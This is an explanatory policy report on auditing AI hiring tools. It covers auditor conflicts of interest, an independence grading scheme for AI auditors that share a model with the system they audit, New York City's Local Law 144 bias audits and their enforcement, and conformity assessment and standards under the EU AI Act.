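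These judgments concern the auditor's diligence and do not show that PIP's freedom to choose its auditor caused the failure. An auditor appointed by the state could also have missed the gel if he had announced every visit. The Gujarat experiment is much better evidence about payment. The PIP case shows why AI auditors should compare records that a provider would find hard to falsify together. If the hiring tool's provider invoiced its customers for 900,000 scored applications but handed over logs of 600,000, the auditor should find out why 300,000 are missing.

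### Remedies for the conflict of interest

| Remedy | How it could help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator assigns the auditor | The provider cannot shop for a lenient one | There may be too few competent auditors to choose from |
| A common pool pays the fee | The client cannot withhold payment | The provider can still shop if it picks the auditor |
| Rotation: the auditor must change every few years | The auditor has no long relationship to protect | A reputation for leniency still attracts the next client |
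| Cooling-off period: a delay before someone can move between auditor and auditee | Auditors don't check their own recent work or court a future employer | The provider still chooses and pays |
| Public employees do the audit | Their salaries don't depend on clients | The state must recruit scarce experts, and officials can be lax too |

Auditor rotation has the most discouraging record. Gujarat already barred firms from auditing a plant more than three years in a row, and its regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, yet false reports were common.

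Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their package depend on each other. If the pool pays well but nobody checks the work, auditors can take the fee without doing a proper audit. Back-checks do little if plants can still hire the most lenient auditor, and random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover an honest audit. On this reasoning, a law that adopted only the cheapest remedy might achieve little. The full package cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively put the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300.

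Random assignment would be harder for AI. An auditor who can inspect a language model may know little about recruitment, and learning how a complicated system works takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such settings. For example, a regulator could choose the hiring tool's auditor at random from a list of firms with the right expertise and appoint that firm for three years. The provider would not be able to renew or end the contract.

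### Public or private auditors?

A government could also employ the auditors itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, mostly in the United States. It divides an audit into three steps (developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence) and examines who does each.

Public bodies did more of the work where an industry had few large firms, where failures could badly hurt outsiders, where the risks were uncertain, and where checking a company's claims was expensive or involved sensitive information. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. In radio device security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only oversee the auditors.

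Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of the most advanced general-purpose AI, especially tests that require access to a model's internals. Private firms, appointed from a pool according to their expertise, could handle governance audits, security audits and black-box tests under public supervision. A large jurisdiction such as the EU might need hundreds of public staff. By the same reasoning, a hiring tool is a weaker candidate for public auditing if many small providers compete, because there would be many audits. A public body could still write the procedure and judge the evidence while private firms collect it.

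The comparison shows how governments divide the work, not whether the division is effective. Aviation may have public auditors because they work better there, or because governments respond to plane crashes. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because government inspections appeared to be failing, which is a reason not to assume that officials make better auditors.

### When the auditor relies on the same AI model

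Auditors increasingly use AI in their own work, which creates a dependence that rules about fees would not remove. Suppose an AI agent rejects job applicants without a human decision, and the auditor uses another AI system to look for wrongful rejections. If both run on the same model, the auditor's system may miss the agent's mistakes because it makes the same ones.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales. Their protocol is for AI agents that act with little supervision. They think a system that scores applications for a human needs only a conventional audit.

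| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the two AI systems share | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model and tools | The agent itself |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Some tools or safeguards, with a different model version | The provider, which controls the logs |
| 2 | An outside firm that the auditee pays | At most a cloud host | Nobody, undetected, once a record is in a log with an outside witness |
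| 3 | A third party that appoints and pays the auditor | No trained component | Nobody, undetected, even while the system creates the record, unless the secure hardware fails |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. An audit gets 0 if the auditor uses the provider's own model and trusts the agent's account of itself, even if a regulator appointed the auditor. If the provider won't disclose which model it uses, the audit can score at most 1 on the second scale. A human who personally repeats a check shares no components with the agent, so the problem doesn't arise for that check.

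The argument for the second scale is statistical. Suppose each AI system misses a given kind of fault with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is:

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If each system misses 10 per cent of faults (p = 0.10) and the misses are unrelated, both miss the same 1 per cent. If the misses are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), both miss the same 10 per cent, and the auditor's system adds nothing. To estimate ρ, Ghanem and Al-Bander use an earlier finding that nine AI judges from seven model families carried only about as much information as two independent ones. Since n judges are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, ρ is about 0.44, and both systems would miss the same 5 per cent or so of faults. Buying a model from another company therefore helps, but much less than it would if the misses were unrelated. The estimate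 of ρ comes from judges that rated AI-generated text, and may not hold for audits.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how often an audit would catch and report a fault that the agent had missed, for the kind of fault it handles worst. The rate is 8.9 per cent for an outside firm that uses the agent's model family, even with tamper-evident records. It is 51.6 per cent for an internal team with unrelated technology and the most secure records, which gets only grade 1 overall because of who employs it. That is higher than the 45.8 per cent for an audit with grade 2 on every scale. Readers therefore need the grades on all three scales, because a single overall grade can mislead.

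These percentages are based on assumptions, not measurements. One is that an outside firm paid by the auditee reports 90 per cent of the faults it catches. Under Gujarat's old rules, back-checks found that about 44 per cent of readings were over the limit, while auditors reported about 16 per cent, so the auditors disclosed at most a little more than a third of violations. This is not strictly a reporting rate, because many auditors had probably never taken the measurement, but it makes 90 per cent look optimistic. At a rate of 35 per cent, the figure for an outside firm with the top grade for both technology and evidence would fall from 77 per cent to about 30.

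## New York City fixes the metric

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best available test of prescribing a metric while leaving much of the procedure open. It covers automated tools for hiring and promotion, and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The City Council passed it in 2021, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection took until April 2023 to finish the detailed rules and began enforcing them that July.

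An employer in the city may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation.

According to JD Supra's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date*, auditors don't count as independent if they helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, work for an employer that wants to use it, or have a financial interest in it. But the employer still hires the auditor, so the auditor has an incentive to please the employer. The same incentive distorted the Gujarat pollution audits.

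The rules leave a good deal to employers and auditors, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* and Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, both explain:

| Question | Answer in the rules |
|---|---|
| Whose data count? | Real applicants' records, from one employer or several, or "test data" if there are too few records |
| Which period? | The auditor may leave out some periods but must disclose it |
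| What if an applicant's sex or race is unknown? | The applicant drops out of the ratios, and the auditor reports how many did |
| What about very small groups? | The auditor may omit the ratio for a group below 2 per cent of the data |
| How low may a ratio be? | There is no limit |
| Does the tool pick good employees? | No test required |
| Does it disadvantage older or disabled applicants? | No test required |

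New York's bias audit ignores age, so it can miss very crude discrimination. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) points out that the first American case of algorithmic hiring bias, which the EEOC settled in 2023, concerned software that automatically rejected all older applicants. A New York audit of that software could have reported excellent ratios.

### Calculating the ratios

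For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and the tool advances 175 of them:

| Group | Advance | Rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 50 of 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 45 of 100 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 45 of 100 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 35 of 100 | 35% | 0.70 |

Women as a whole have a ratio of 0.84 (40 per cent against 47.5 per cent for men), and so do black applicants as a whole. Both ratios are above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. Only the combined categories show the ratio of 0.70 for black women, so the city was right to require them.

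Many tools score each applicant and leave the decision to the employer. Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* describes the calculation for these tools. The auditor finds the median score of all applicants, calculates the share of each group that scored above it (the "scoring rate"), and divides each group's scoring rate by the highest group's rate.

Suppose the hiring tool scores four men at 82, 71, 45 and 38, and four women at 57, 54, 49 and 41. The median of the eight scores is 51.5. Two men and two women score above it, so both scoring rates are 50 per cent and the impact ratio is 1.00.

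The supermarket chain, however, interviews nobody who scores below 60. At that cut-off two men get interviews and no women do, so the ratio for women is zero. An employer with a cut-off of 40 would advance all four women and three of the men, and the ratio for men would be 0.75. The official figure describes an employer that sets its cut-off at the median, and there may be no such employer. Gerchick and colleagues call the median cut-off unrealistic and recommend measuring disparities at every point in the range of scores. The median is practical, though, because an auditor can calculate it without knowing any employer's cut-off.

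Auditors had trouble applying even the simple definition of the ratio. If four Pacific Islanders joined the 400 applicants and three of them advanced, their rate of 75 per cent would be the highest and so become the benchmark, lowering the ratio for white applicants from 1.00 to 0.63. An auditor who decides that such a small group shouldn't be the benchmark but still reports its ratio gets 1.58, although no ratio should exceed 1 under the city's definition. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54 per cent of the audits they examined, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the benchmark.

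The exemption for small groups also wrongly depends on a group's share of applicants instead of the number of people in it. A software company that pools the records of 100,000 applicants may omit the ratio for a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a reliable comparison, while an employer with 200 applicants has to calculate one for a group of six. The auditor must still publish an omitted group's size and its selection or scoring rate, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Audit Law* (2023), so a reader could work out the missing ratio. Wright and colleagues found that published audits left out a fifth of all ratios under this exemption, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

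### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city kept no public register, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits, and all the low ratios involved race or a combination of race and sex.

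The reported ratios may be far from the true ones because many applicants don't state their sex or race. Some 83 per cent of the audits had such gaps, and several lacked demographic data for far more people than they had it for. To see how much this could matter, suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so that the ratio for women is 0.80, and another 20 applicants didn't state their sex. Gerchick and colleagues assume that all the unknown applicants belong to one group and ask what its selection rate could then be. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s advanced, and there are x unknown ones:

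s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

The women's rate is then between 40/120 and 60/120, or 33 to 50 per cent. If the men's rate stays at 50 per cent, the ratio for women could be anything from 0.67 to 1.00. In the published audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8 when calculated this way.

That is a worst case, and Gerchick and colleagues admit that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones, the share that could be below 0.8 fell to 28 per cent. Both figures show that a reported ratio of 0.85 is weak reassurance when it leaves out much of the applicant pool, though neither is an estimate of how many tools are biased.

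The source of the data varied too. About three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants and 16 per cent used test data. The researchers couldn't identify the source for the rest. The rules define test data only as data that isn't historical. One audit used scores produced by a random-number generator, so applicants could learn nothing from it about the hiring tool.

Auditors who used real records could combine applicants from several employers, with the effects shown in the earlier supermarket and hospital examples. Gerchick and colleagues think that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all on tools from the vendor HireVue, probably contain results from the same analyses. The rules permit this, but an applicant to one of these companies often couldn't tell how much of the data came from that company, or whether any did.

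Auditors had noticed how much discretion the rules left them. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked with the law, most of them providers of audits or related services, between July 2023 and January 2024. One said that the official guidance barely mentions how to sample data, and that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows "that would give stellar results". Auditors reported that some of their colleagues inferred applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules forbid. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the American population is about half male.

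Getting the data was often the hardest part. The law binds the employer, but the software vendor usually holds the records, and the city has no power over vendors based elsewhere. Some auditors had to press vendors hard, and others ran into confidentiality agreements between the vendor and the employer.

### Why so few audits are public

Wright and colleagues tested whether job applicants could find the audits. In October and November 2023, they had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The employers came mainly from a list of organisations that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample provides little evidence about employers such as warehouses and restaurants.

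| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The search would have missed notices that employers send only to people who have already applied.

Some 95 per cent of the employers in the study had no audit on their websites, but they weren't necessarily breaking the law. They might not use such a tool, or might use one that the law doesn't cover. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply but cannot tell whether the others are violating the law.

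The difficulty comes from the law's definition of a covered tool, which must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in another way.

If the supermarket chain, the hospital and the council were all in New York, the city's law would cover the supermarket's tool, because a score below 60 decides the outcome. The hospital could say that its recruiters give more weight to experience than to the ranking, and the council could say that it uses the score only to break ties. Outsiders could not easily contradict them. The same software would then need an audit only at the supermarket, whereas under the EU's AI Act it is high-risk at all three.

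The narrow definition was deliberate. Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules and found that civil society groups often wanted to delete the "substantially assist" condition because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry groups wanted to keep the condition, and the final rules included it.

Employers' answers suggest that the definition matters. Wright and colleagues contacted employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. Two of the other three supplied audits that the students had missed. The third used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

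Some employers also seem to have commissioned audits without publishing them. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors told Groves and colleagues about clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool but declined to post it. The auditors also said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market have a ratio below 0.8 for some group. Yet in the audits that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. One employer had taken down a report with two low ratios before the students began their search, and didn't respond when asked about it.

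Employers would produce this pattern if they published good results and withheld bad ones, but a few interviews and one deleted report don't prove that they did. The selection looks less extreme in the later collection by Gerchick and colleagues, where more than half of the audits contained at least one low ratio. The two figures are closer than they seem, because a single audit may report twenty or more ratios and is counted if any one of them is low.

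### Who was checking?

Publishing a bad audit result could be riskier for an employer than withholding it. Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so a ratio of 0.6 doesn't violate it, but an applicant's lawyer could use that ratio as evidence in a discrimination suit. Withholding the audit is a violation, for which Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year. Whether the fine deters employers depends on how likely they are to be caught.

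The chance appears to have been small. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt give a fuller account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so gains from stricter enforcement.

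The city relied mainly on complaints. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, and most never reached the responsible department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Very few people complained, probably because applicants who see no notice have no reason to suspect that a tool was involved.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found little wrong. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they identified 17 potential violations, involving issues such as audit quality, auditor independence, the data and the public posting. Because both reviews covered only companies that had published audits, the reviews don't show how many employers should have published one and didn't.

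The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. Among other things, it promised to track complaints properly, monitor whether audits take place each year, and consult the city's technology office about the audits' quality. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to follow up all 17 suspected breaches, although it might review some of them.

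The department's reply is weak on the main point. It can't expect to find evidence against employers that publish nothing if it waits for complaints from applicants who don't know a tool has scored them. Sources disagree about whether it can act without a complaint. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that the law allows proactive enforcement but the city rarely uses it.

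Enforcement may become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City*, a law firm alert from November 2026, reports that the department has more money, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm names algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. This is a forecast by lawyers who advise businesses, and better staffing does not by itself show that the city has begun to pursue employers with missing audits.

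New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. Local Law 144 was still in effect when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reviewed it in August.

### Metric, discretion or enforcement?

The metric is a poor explanation for the shortage of public audits. An employer that says the law doesn't cover its tool never calculates a ratio, so a better metric would make no difference. The 23 employers' claims to be outside the law therefore suggest that the shortage comes from employers' discretion to decide whether the law covers them, although some of them may really not use such tools. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that clients often began by asking whether the law was worth spending money on.

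Discretion can't explain why some employers commissioned audits and then withheld them, because those employers had accepted that the law covered them. Weak enforcement combined with the fear of lawsuits explains this better. That fear may now be partly fading, because the EEOC's retreat in 2026 from its guidelines on unequal outcomes makes a federal investigation less likely. Employers still face private plaintiffs and the city's human rights commission. If employers start to publish more low ratios, the federal threat was probably an important reason for hiding them.

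The published audits would reveal little even if the city covered every hiring tool and caught every violator. The supermarket could still lawfully post an audit based largely on other employers' applicants, with a perfect ratio at a median score that it doesn't use as its cut-off. Gerchick and colleagues' findings on pooling, test data and missing applicants all concern what the rules allow.

Most of these faults, though, lie in the procedure rather than the impact ratio. The same ratio would be much more informative if auditors had to calculate it for each employer, at the cut-off that employer uses, and show how far the missing applicants could change it. The use of the median, which the city chose, is a fault in the metric itself. A better procedure would not fix other weaknesses either, since no impact ratio by sex and race can detect age discrimination or show that a tool picks good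 employees.

Many of the auditors are more forgiving. One compared the law to a first pancake, which comes out badly but has to be made before the better ones. Another said the law had led clients to document their AI systems and discuss how to use them responsibly. Wright and colleagues, despite their criticisms, also think the law is most likely to do good by making employers stop and measure what their tools do. Auditors who sell advice on responsible AI have a commercial reason to see this benefit, but the company that stopped using its tools in New York is some evidence that employers react to the law.

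No one knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. Finding out would require comparable audits of the same tools over several years. Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers or auditors had replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address.

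## The EU AI Act leaves most of the method to providers

New York City's law prescribes a number for auditors to calculate, but in practice it lets employers decide whether the law applies to them. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, covers hiring tools however employers use them, but it prescribes no metric or pass mark and lets the providers of most listed high-risk systems check their own systems.

### What the provider has to achieve

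The Act's demands on the system itself, known as the essential requirements, are in Articles 9 to 15. Each describes a result or a practice and leaves the provider to work out the details:

| Article | Requirement | What it could mean for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life | Ask whether the tool marks down career breaks |
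| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine them for bias | Compare the recruiters' verdicts on men and women in each batch |
| 11 | Write technical documentation before sale | Record the design, the data and the test results |
| 12 | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | Keep a trace of each scoring run |
| 13 | Give deployers clear instructions | Tell the hospital how accurate the scores are |
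| 14 | Allow effective human oversight | Let recruiters understand and overrule a score |
| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Score well, and resist instructions hidden in a CV |

Article 17 also requires the provider to run a quality management system, a written set of policies and procedures with 13 elements. These include test procedures, data management, incident reporting and a statement of who is accountable for what. The provider's rule about comparing batches of training data would be one of its data management procedures. The Act scales this duty to the size of the company, and in 2026 the European Union extended a simplified version from the smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones.

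Article 43 requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale, and another whenever the provider substantially modifies it. Two annexes describe how to carry out the assessment.

### Annex VI: the provider checks itself

Annex VI is less than a page long and contains three checks. The provider first verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the essential requirements. Finally, it verifies that the AI system's design and development process and the plan for monitoring it after sale match the documentation.

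For the hiring tool, a compliance officer might confirm that the batch policy exists, read the test reports, and check that the engineers built the version the documents describe. The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the tool, registers it in an EU database, and keeps the documentation for ten years. The hospital receives the instructions and can see the declaration, but it has no right to the test reports.

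This is a loosely specified first-party audit. Annex VI has no rule about who in the company does the checking, so the head of data could assess the batches she approved herself. It sets no sample size, and none of its three steps requires anyone to run the tool again. The provider tests the tool earlier, under Article 9, and the assessment consists largely of reading about those tests.

Outside checks come later, if at all, from national market surveillance authorities. They can demand the documentation and data sets and, as a last resort, the source code. They can also order a provider to correct or withdraw a system. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. How much this deters a careless provider depends on how often the authorities check, which was also the weak point of New York's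 law.

### Annex VII: a notified body checks

Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses both the quality management system and the technical documentation. It proceeds in roughly this order:

1. The provider applies to a notified body and declares that it has not made the same application to another one.
2. The notified body assesses the quality management system and gives a reasoned decision.
3. It examines the technical documentation. Where relevant to its task, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if appropriate through a remote connection.
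4. If the evidence is too thin, it can ask for more or require further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
5. It can demand access to the trained model and its parameters, but only on a reasoned request, and only once all other reasonable means of verification have proved insufficient.
6. It issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons. If the training data are at fault, the provider must retrain the system before it applies again.
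7. It returns for periodic audits, may visit the places where the provider designs and tests the system, and may run additional tests.

In Casper and colleagues' terms, the notified body gets outside-the-box access early and white-box access last. That order suits many questions about bias, for which Goyal and colleagues found that more outputs were more useful than access to the model's internals. But the data the notified body gets are the provider's, and Annex VII gives it no right to see employers' records of whom they interviewed.

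The provider normally chooses its notified body, as PIP did for its breast implants, and the Act has no rule against choosing a lenient one. It does require notified bodies to inform each other when they refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate, so a provider that fails with one cannot try another without the second body knowing.

### Which systems take which route

| System | Who carries out the assessment |
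|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, including hiring, credit, exams and most policing tools | The provider, under Annex VI |
| Biometric systems (for example, face recognition) whose provider has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider chooses between Annex VI and Annex VII |
| Other biometric systems on the list | A notified body, under Annex VII |
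| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law prescribes, with the AI requirements added |

Seven of the eight areas on the Act's list therefore take the first route, self-assessment. Legislators explained in the preamble to the 2024 Act that professional certifiers had experience in product safety, while the listed uses posed different kinds of risk. A laboratory that can test a pacemaker may not know how to test a recruitment tool for discrimination. The legislators called the arrangement suitable "at least in an initial phase", and the Act allows the Commission to move these seven areas to Annex VII later, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

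This reasoning explains why the EU didn't want to require every provider to use a notified body in the first year. It is a weaker argument for letting providers assess themselves, because the provider of a hiring tool may have as little experience of testing for discrimination as a notified body does, and it has a financial interest in passing.

When Annex VII applies to a biometric system for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, so the provider cannot choose one. For these few systems, the EU has adopted assessment by public employees, one of the remedies for auditors' conflicts of interest.

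### Who picks the metric and the pass mark

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" without defining accuracy or the level. The Commission must work with measurement bodies to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but providers need not use them. Article 9 requires providers to test the system against metrics and thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit its purpose. Providers must state the accuracy metrics and levels in the instructions for use, and explain in the technical documentation why their performance metrics are appropriate.

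Of the five things a law can fix about a check, the Act fixes that it takes place and who carries it out. It outlines the procedure but leaves the provider to choose the metric and the pass mark.

This leaves room for flattering choices. The hiring tool agrees with experienced recruiters on 81 per cent of applications. Suppose that figure comes from 1,000 old applications, of which the recruiters judged 200 suitable:

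| | Recruiters: suitable | Recruiters: unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Tool selects | 100 | 90 |
| Tool rejects | 100 | 710 |

The tool and the recruiters agree on 810 applications (100 + 710), or 81 per cent. But the tool finds only half of the suitable candidates, and only 100 of the 190 it selects are suitable. A program that rejected everybody would agree with the recruiters on 800 applications, or 80 per cent. A provider could set a threshold of 80 per cent before the test, pass, and print "81 per cent accurate" in the instructions. If it measured the share of suitable candidates found instead, it would have to print 50 per cent.

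The provider could do something similar with bias by choosing the pooled impact ratio of 0.87.

An authority could challenge these choices by arguing that agreement with recruiters is a poor metric when four applications in five are unsuitable, or that pooled data conceal the kind of bias that Article 10 requires the provider to look for. The provider would then have to defend the reasons it had written down in advance. The Act also requires the provider to set thresholds before testing, so it cannot lawfully try six metrics and keep the best. But the authority would first have to open the file, and would then be arguing about the word "appropriate" with a company that knows the system far better.

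The Act is stricter about the use of sensitive data. To compare ethnic groups, a provider needs to know applicants' ethnic origin, which EU privacy law specially protects. Under Article 4a, added in 2026, the provider may process such data to find and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and no other party may have access to them. These conditions do not apply to comparisons between men and women, because sex is not a specially protected category. Read literally, the conditions would make it hard for any outside auditor to repeat a provider's ethnic comparison, since the auditor is another party and the data may already have been deleted.

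### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act relies on technical standards to fill in the details, so providers do not have to invent everything. The EU has legislated for products in this way since 1985, with essential requirements in the law and technical specifications in European standards. For AI, the Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts them. The Commission then reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

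Under Article 40, a system that follows a cited harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to show that the system does not comply. Following a standard on logging, however, creates no presumption that the system meets the accuracy requirements.

Standards remain voluntary, and a provider may meet the requirements by other means if it documents them, but in practice the choice may be narrower. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened an inquiry into the AI standards in September 2025, says that following harmonised standards can be the only practical way for companies to demonstrate compliance. If that proves true for AI, whatever metrics and procedures the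 standards contain will become close to compulsory, and providers' freedom to choose their own method will have been temporary.

Under Article 41, the European Commission may write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or produce standards that do not meet the request or neglect fundamental rights. It may do so only if no suitable standard is already cited or expected soon. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as standards but are stricter, because a provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least as good. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write any. It said it might issue guidance to fill gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards were inadequate.

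### The first standard, and the missing ones

The first standard to arrive, EN 18286:2026, sets requirements for the quality management system that a company must have under Article 17. It applies to every sector. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives 12 July 2026 as its adoption date and 14 October as the date it takes effect as a harmonised standard, following a Commission decision in the Official Journal.

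According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, the standard gives providers a framework for governance, control over the system's life cycle, and documentation. The law firm CMS found in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* that the October 2025 draft turned Article 17 into controls that a company can put into practice and audit. The Commission wanted a new standard because it had judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17, since that standard uses a different concept of risk and has a different overall purpose. According to BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026), the practical gaps in ISO/IEC 42001 include reporting serious incidents and communicating with authorities, both of which Article 17 requires and ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover at all.

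EN 18286 makes a process audit of the hiring tool's provider easier because the auditor can work through the standard's clauses. But like ISO/IEC 42001, it does not specify what the tool must achieve, so the provider would still set the batch policy's limit of five percentage points.

The standards that could settle more of the method were still unfinished in July 2026. The European Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including quality management, risk management, the quality of data sets, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. EN 18286, which covers quality management, came out that month and was the first standard for the Act. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) shows that the cybersecurity standard was still in draft then. CEN and CENELEC had aimed to deliver the key standards by the last quarter of 2026.

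It is hard to predict how much the later standards will specify. The European Commission intends to review them against a checklist that calls for reproducible tests and no room for arbitrary choices. To pass, an accuracy standard would have to be fairly exact about how to measure accuracy. But it would also have to cover face recognition, exam marking and recruitment, and no single pass mark could suit all three. The standard could plausibly specify how providers should choose, calculate and report a metric, but let them decide what score is good enough. When Commission staff reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

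### Why the EU postponed the rules

The late standards were the main reason for the amending regulation of July 2026. The rules for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The amendment entered into force on 27 July and moved that date to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

Besides the late standards and national authorities, the European Union cited a lack of common specifications and guidance, and the risk that member states would interpret the rules differently without them. In effect, it admitted that requirements such as "appropriate accuracy" are hard to apply on their own, at least for companies that want to know in advance whether they comply.

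The Commission had proposed making the rules' start date depend on when compliance support was ready. Legislators replaced this with fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Providers now have a date to plan for, but the rules will apply from then even if the accuracy standard is missing. The hiring tool's provider would then have to choose its own metric and defend the choice without a presumption in its favour.

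Some tools will escape the assessment for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the rules apply, it may keep selling the same type and model without certification until it significantly changes the design. A provider could therefore release its hiring tool in November 2027 to avoid certification, though the advantage might not last, because software changes often. It is less clear what happens when the supplier of the underlying language model replaces the model but the provider doesn't change its own code.

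### What changed in conformity assessment

None of the amendments gives the hiring tool an outside auditor. Among the listed uses, notified bodies still deal only with biometrics. Most of the changes concern products:

- A body that already assesses products under laws such as the one on medical devices may, under certain conditions, also assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That window closes in January 2028, about six months before the rules for products apply, so bodies that want to continue will need designation under the AI Act.
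- Such a body can apply for designation under both laws in a single procedure. A new list of codes specifies which kinds of AI each body is competent to assess.
- If a product's safety law lets the manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead of a notified body, the manufacturer keeps that option when the product contains high-risk AI.
- If a system is both part of a regulated product and on the list of high-risk uses, the provider follows the product law's procedure.
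- The Commission becomes responsible for assessments before sale of systems that its AI Office supervises, where those systems need a third-party assessment.

Under the Act's definition, AI in a product is high-risk only if the product requires third-party assessment. But in the third change, the legislators state that this does not automatically oblige the manufacturer to hire a notified body.

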